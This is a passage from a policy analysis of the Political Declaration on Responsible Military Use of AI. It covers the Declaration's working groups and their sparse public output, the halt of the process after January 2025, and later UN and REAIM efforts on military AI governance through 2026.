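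Both arguments have merit, and the states could have reconciled them by giving the dangerous uses their own working group. Instead, they divided the work by the Declaration's measures, so each group had to cover everything from payroll software to targeting and decide where to begin.

Finally, the United States wanted annual plenaries to continue indefinitely, with smaller groups of countries holding exchanges, workshops and wargames between them. These groups would report to the next plenary, which would record the lessons, debate what to do next and set the agenda for the following year. This is a sensible design for a voluntary process, because a fixed date gives officials a reason to finish their work and small groups can go into more detail than 60 delegations can. But it depends on the plenary taking place, since the groups would otherwise have nobody to report to. The officials who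 described the plan mentioned no permanent secretariat that could call the next meeting if the United States did not.

### How the groups divided the measures

The plenary chose five countries to lead three working groups for a year. The leaders presented their plans and invited any interested endorsing state to take part.

| Group | Leaders in March 2024 | Measures | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
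| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Defined uses, testing, safeguards |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care, auditable records, training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C, D | Legal review, senior oversight, unintended bias |

The United States took assurance, the most technical of the three, because it had a "particular comparative advantage" there, Mortelmans told Breaking Defense. Stewart warned that even the simplest part of assurance, defining what a system is for, was not easy. She gave the example of lawyers fined for citing fake cases from ChatGPT in court briefs, and pointed out that the stakes there were not military.

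Austria led the oversight group alone at first, and Germany later joined as co-chair. Austria was also among the leading advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and six weeks after the plenary it hosted a conference on them in Vienna. More than 1,000 people from 144 countries attended, according to Palayer and Bruun.

The five states leading the working groups were three NATO members, a Gulf monarchy and a neutral state. None came from Africa, Latin America or East Asia. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), held that spring, Stewart's deputy called Singapore, South Korea and Japan "key, key partners" and praised their contributions at the plenary, but none of the three led a group.

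The working groups' subjects could not be kept as separate in practice as they were on paper. The oversight group took unintended bias as a policy matter, but a ministry finds bias by testing, which belonged to the assurance group. Legal reviewers also need test results. The oversight group could recommend that a senior official or a lawyer approve a system, but it would have needed the assurance group to specify what evidence that person should request.

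No working group took up Measure A, on adoption by the armed forces. This is understandable, since it covers the other nine measures and has little technical content to discuss. The national briefings at the plenary dealt with it to some extent, but they were voluntary and only some states gave one. The three groups were working out how to carry out the measures well, and none was responsible for finding out which states had adopted them. Measure A would also have been the easiest to compare across states, since a group could have asked each endorsing state whether its armed forces had issued an order, on what date and under whose authority.

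### What the groups did after the plenary

None of the three groups appears to have published a paper, a technical standard or a report on an exercise. The public evidence of their work is one event at the United Nations and a few sentences that Austria and Germany wrote the following year.

The event took place on 29 October 2024 under the title "Delivering Concrete Solutions" and lasted 72 minutes. In describing it, the organisers listed expert-level exchanges, the sharing of best practices and capacity-building, but did not name a particular exchange or practice. Palayer and Bruun, who cite the event, add the development of technical standards to the groups' tasks. A standard would have been the easiest product for an outsider to check, because engineers must be able to read a standard to use it.

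On the same day, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office opened an invitation-only forum on responsible AI in Reston, Virginia. Officials from NATO and Indo-Pacific countries attended, and the programme included a demonstration of the toolkit. Meetings like this probably served some of the plenary's aims, but this was a Pentagon event that companies and academics also attended, and DefenseScoop's report on it does not mention the working groups.

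The best available evidence of what the groups achieved in their first year is in the submissions that governments sent by 11 April 2025 for Guterres's United Nations report. Austria wrote that it and Germany had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices in addressing challenges and in formulating policies". Germany confirmed that it co-chaired the oversight group and said it was actively engaged in carrying out the Declaration. Neither described a specific practice or said how many states had taken part. The report reproduces submissions from 31 states, but none from the United States, Bahrain, Canada or Portugal, which led the other two groups.

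Other endorsing states expressed support for the Declaration. Lithuania and Japan wanted more countries to join, and Italy summarised several of the measures. France, also an endorser, described its approach to legal review, testing and training without mentioning the Declaration, and called for a single international framework. Israel, which had endorsed by October 2024, proposed a list of practical steps for all states. The list repeated measures B, C and E, on lawful use, senior oversight and appropriate care, almost word for word, but omitted those on bias, auditing, training and testing. The three measures it kept are among the hardest to check because they all rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately".

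Japan's submission comes closest to showing a measure in use. It repeats measure H nearly verbatim and describes a policy that Japan's defence ministry published in July 2024, four months after the plenary. The policy names seven fields in which the ministry will concentrate its use of AI, from identifying targets to administrative work, and states that human involvement is essential. These fields are much broader than a defined use for a particular system. Japan did not credit the working groups with the policy, and four months is a short time for a ministry to write one from scratch.

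The State Department official had promised "concrete steps", but the assurance and accountability groups have left no public evidence of any. The only evidence that the oversight group's sharing took place is its chairs' statement that it did. The lack of publications does not prove that the groups were idle, because private exchanges could have improved a test plan or a training course without leaving a public record.

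### The State Department and the October 2024 memorandum

Stewart's bureau, part of Jenkins's arms control branch of the State Department, managed the Declaration day to day and put much of its effort into recruiting countries to join. Paul Dean, Stewart's principal deputy, had recently led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam to discuss military AI among other subjects. He told reporters that the department deliberately sought countries from every region and at every stage of using the technology. The bureau also handled chemical weapons and the stalled nuclear talks with Russia and China.

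Dean's answers show a limit to the help on offer. He said the plenary had produced "an ambitious work plan" and spoke several times of building states' capacity to carry out the measures. When a reporter asked whether South-East Asian governments had requested assistance in adopting military AI, he replied that the effort was "not aimed at building any specific technical capacity" and concerned rules of behaviour. The distinction makes sense for a diplomat who does not want to appear to be promoting arms sales. It works less well for measure I, because even a small ministry that understands the rule needs test ranges, data and engineers to test a system rigorously.

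On 24 October 2024, Biden ordered the State Department to write, within 120 days, a strategy for promoting international norms on AI (*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden 2024). The strategy was to advance the measures in the Declaration and the practices in the memorandum. The memorandum also lists the Declaration among the international frameworks with which any new norms should be as consistent as possible. In its fact sheet on the memorandum, the White House counted 56 endorsing states, two more than at the plenary.

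This gave the Declaration stronger backing than a speech or a press release, because several departments now had an order to support it. But the passage on international norms does not mention the plenary or the working groups. The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden was due to leave office.

The memorandum was more specific about what American agencies had to do at home. Biden required a framework under which each agency using AI in national security systems would keep an annual inventory of its "high-impact" uses, test them, train their users and have a waiver procedure. The secretaries of state and defense also had to report to the president on all their tasks within 270 days, and then annually for at least five years. A working group could have proposed something similar to all endorsing states, such as a yearly count of high-consequence systems that had passed a senior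 review. Such a count would reveal little to an enemy.

Such a proposal would naturally have gone to the second plenary, planned for 2025. The group leaders were to spend the year gathering views from other governments for that meeting. The United States hoped that endorsing states would take turns as host, but they had not settled on a location when the first meeting ended. In April 2025, Israel told the United Nations that it looked forward to "joining future meetings of this initiative".

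## What happened after January 2025

The endorsing states had planned a second plenary for 2025, but Donald Trump returned to office that January. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury, analysts who follow the international talks on military AI, wrote in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* in February 2026 that "the process stopped" with the change of administration. That July, they wrote in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* that the United States "has suspended its efforts". They mention no plan to resume.

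Neither article dates the halt more precisely. In April 2025, Germany still described itself as co-chair of the oversight group and Israel still expected future meetings, so either the work had continued for a while or nobody had told the other governments that it had ended. In the 2026 edition of the yearbook, Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin cover military AI in 2025 at length but mention the Declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in Guterres's report.

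Halting the meetings is different from withdrawing endorsement, and Vestner and Cleobury do not report that the United States or any other state has withdrawn. A state would presumably withdraw by public statement, as with endorsement. The halt fits badly with the declaration's closing commitment to continue discussions, but that commitment has no timetable and applies to every endorsing state. The other states were free to meet without the United States, but they had no secretariat and had not chosen a next host, so one of them would have had to volunteer.

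### American practice at home

It is harder to judge whether the United States has abandoned the practices themselves. On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, released a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and allows "any lawful use" of AI with no further limits.

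That standard corresponds to only one of the ten measures, B, on lawful use. Most of the others go beyond what the law requires. For instance, promotion software that its users do not understand may well be legal, but it does not meet measure G. For weapons, much depends on how a government interprets the law. According to Palayer and Bruun, the United States argued at the 2025 Geneva talks that human judgment and control are useful guidance for complying with international humanitarian law but are not existing legal requirements. Under that interpretation, a weapon might meet the new standard with very little human control.

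A strategy does not repeal other rules, and Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews appear to have stayed in force until at least September 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described Trump's June 2026 memorandum as an order to speed up adoption, but the memorandum also called for rigorous testing. The United States seems to have kept some of the practices while losing interest in promoting them abroad.

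### The American votes at the United Nations

The change abroad is easier to document. In 2024, the United States voted for two General Assembly resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on LAWS, but in December 2025 it voted against their successors. The 2024 figures below come from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), and the others come from Palayer and Bruun.

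| Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia |
| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 80/57 (2025) | LAWS | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same five and Belarus |

The Trump administration explained its vote on the military AI text in the Assembly's disarmament committee by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology and American forces, as quoted by Just Security. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the United Nations would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

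Resolution 80/58 set up only three days of informal talks, so the objection makes more sense as a response to where those talks might lead. Guterres had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, and Vestner and Cleobury thought the meeting was a step towards one. Palayer and Bruun think the change of administration, geopolitical tensions and objections to the wording probably all contributed to the American and Israeli votes on LAWS.

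The United States then stayed away from the talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Earlier that year, it had also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss arms control. According to Just Security, the commission could therefore meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

The stated objections do not explain why the administration stopped the meetings, because none of them applies to the Declaration, a voluntary American text outside the United Nations. Vestner and Cleobury argue more broadly that the administration has no interest in building international norms or in helping others carry out principles of responsible AI. This explanation fits the halt better, but they infer it from the votes and strategy documents and cite no official statement about the Declaration.

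The administration has still been willing to discuss military AI with China. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as requiring only that a human be involved before a "major military operation" begins. The second version would let an autonomous weapon choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation.

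### The summits in Seoul and A Coruña

With the plenaries halted, the REAIM summits became the main forum outside the United Nations where governments discussed how to apply principles for the responsible military use of AI.

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61, later 63 | Yes | No |
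| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35, later 45 | No | No |

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) estimated that about 30 governments attended without endorsing it, although it contained little more than the minimum states could agree on. The Blueprint also gave little guidance on how to carry out its 20 actions. The organisers of the next summit, in Spain, wanted that summit's outcome document to provide this guidance, much as the Declaration's working groups were supposed to do for its ten measures.

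The Spanish summit, postponed from September 2025, drew 85 countries, but only 35 had endorsed the new text by the time the summit closed. Support grew afterwards. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives a count of 40 endorsers on 26 February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45.

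Several people at the summit blamed the weak support on tensions between the United States and Europe, which made some governments wary of joint texts, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If Afina is right, the Declaration's working groups might have met the same resistance once they proposed something specific.

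Four of the six states that led those groups, Austria, Canada, Germany and Portugal, are on the Spanish list, but the United States and Bahrain are not. Norway, Pakistan and the Philippines, which had not endorsed the Declaration when Depp wrote in March 2024, are also on the list. Lithuania and Malawi, which have endorsed the Declaration, are not. REAIM's supporters therefore overlap a good deal with the Declaration's, but the two groups are not the same.

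RSIS doubted in February that there would be a fourth summit, but in June Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

### China's position

According to Just Security, China objected mainly to the Seoul text's language on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. But two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. That statement was narrower than the Seoul sentence, which may be why China accepted it. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

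At A Coruña, Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official in the Chinese foreign ministry, presented China's approach, "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li called on states to stop pursuing absolute military advantage, comply with international humanitarian law and sort AI into tiers with different controls. He also wanted the United Nations to help build rules based on broad consensus. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes the ministry's summary.

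Li also said that "relevant weapon systems" should always remain under human control. The Declaration does not require this, so China's proposal is stronger on this point. But the summary does not define "relevant" and has no equivalent of the Declaration's measures on testing, audits and training.

The same article reports why Jin Liang, a journalist at Beijing Daily, thinks China did not sign in A Coruña. Jin mentions the vagueness of "responsible use", the risk of entrenching Western dominance and China's need for room to catch up. This is Jin's analysis, not the ministry's own explanation.

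China voted for Resolution 80/58, attended the June talks and supported a new UN process. It is more guarded about autonomous weapons. It publicly favours a binding instrument but abstained on Resolution 80/57. In the Geneva expert group, it has joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the talks cover only "lethal" systems, according to Palayer and Bruun. Most states want to drop that word. Vestner and Cleobury expect China to be cautious about rules that would limit its current military advantages.

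### Talks at the United Nations

The June 2026 exchanges were the first UN gathering of states on military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The participants did not agree on any of them, but most thought further talks would be useful.

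Most of the states present wanted a permanent process, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a UN format open to any member state. Some suggested that it focus on particular subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Russia said it would accept a consensus-based dialogue and proposed holding it in the Disarmament Commission, whose formal session the United States had just prevented.

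In October 2026, UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) described it as the first international forum of its kind, although REAIM had brought similar groups together since 2023. The forum is separate from the process that states discussed in June, because UNIDIR is a research institute. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. It belongs to a centre that UNIDIR opened that summer with money from all five major nuclear powers, so the United States has helped to pay for UN research on military AI while staying away from the talks between states.

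The talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. In September 2025, 42 states, including Austria, Germany and Portugal, said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the expert group's draft text. The United States wanted to spend five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). On 21 November 2026, the parties to the weapons convention agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Even binding rules would not apply to the other military uses of AI that the Declaration covers.

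### Proposals for taking over the work

Shortly after the A Coruña summit, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn proposed in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM take over some of the Declaration's capacity-building. They argue that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have run REAIM from the start and can continue without much help from the United States or China. They add that armed forces are already adopting AI and want to learn how to use it safely, while UN talks move slowly and concentrate on restrictions.

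The endorsing states could build on the text adopted in A Coruña, which calls for regional centres of excellence, lists of national contacts and exchanges of good practice. It also encourages each government to appoint an official to coordinate responsible use, whom other governments could then contact.

REAIM would still have to solve two problems that the plenary also faced. First, it has no permanent body to continue work between summits. An expert commission set up after the first summit recommended a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, but RSIS found neither in the A Coruña text. Second, participants may not speak candidly, which was the reason Stewart gave for limiting the plenary to governments. The summits hold closed sessions, which could help if ministries sent technical staff as well as diplomats.

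Other governments would prefer fewer forums. Guterres's report records the view that initiatives outside the United Nations, though useful, risk fragmenting the effort and could undermine more inclusive talks. Vestner and Cleobury agree that overlapping processes divide effort, and they favour a UN working group as the central forum. Overlapping processes are a burden, especially for a small foreign ministry that has to send the same few people to every meeting.

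The argument for using a single forum is stronger for negotiating rules than for practical help. Two forums drafting rival rules on the same weapons can obstruct each other, whereas attending two workshops on testing mostly just takes up a government's time. A single forum also doesn't guarantee progress. The UN Disarmament Commission includes every member state and works by consensus, and one government's objection stopped it from meeting formally in 2026. A UN group could draft common principles while REAIM organised training and exercises, provided that the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsor both efforts, kept the two jobs separate.

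### The Declaration's influence on later texts

Much of the A Coruña text resembles the Declaration. The table compares the Declaration's ten measures with the closest passages in *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026).

| Measure | Closest passage in Pathways to Action |
|---|---|
| A. Adoption | Doctrine and procedures; a national focal point |
| B. Lawful use | Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
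| C. Senior oversight | Clear chains of command; no role for senior officials in approving systems |
| D. Unintended bias | Named as a challenge that better assurance can address |
| E. Appropriate care | Risk assessments before deployment, with regular updates |
| F. Auditable records | Audit trails, documentation and incident reporting |
| G. Training | Training for operators and commanders, with a practice phase before operational use |
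| H. Defined uses | Defined use cases for which a system has passed testing |
| I. Testing | Testing in proportion to benefits and risks, with certification where appropriate |
| J. Safeguards | Nothing on switching a system off |

The resemblance does not prove that *Pathways to Action* drew on the Declaration, which it never mentions. It presents itself as a continuation of the Call to Action and the Blueprint, and also takes note of the expert commission's report. Legal review, testing and training were also established practice before either text. Many of the same governments endorsed both texts, so their officials may well have carried ideas from one to the other, but the public record does not show it.

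The later text is more specific in some respects. Governments are to consider sharing their methods for legal review, visiting one another's facilities and setting up crisis communications.

The Declaration's influence is clearer where a government cites it or repeats its distinctive wording. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 cited it, and Israel's and Japan's submissions to Guterres in 2025 repeated its wording. The EU told the United Nations that work under the Declaration was "a valuable contribution to the broader international debate", but did not credit it in that passage with any change in policy.

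In September 2024, Carnegie Council noted that Israel had endorsed neither the Declaration nor the REAIM texts, and urged American diplomats to recruit allies that might be among the worst abusers of military AI. Israel, which was already using AI to help select targets, endorsed the Declaration within weeks, but it did not join the Seoul Blueprint and is not on the Spanish list. The endorsement shows that Washington could recruit a government that REAIM had failed to win over, but there is no public evidence that it changed how Israeli forces choose or check their targets.
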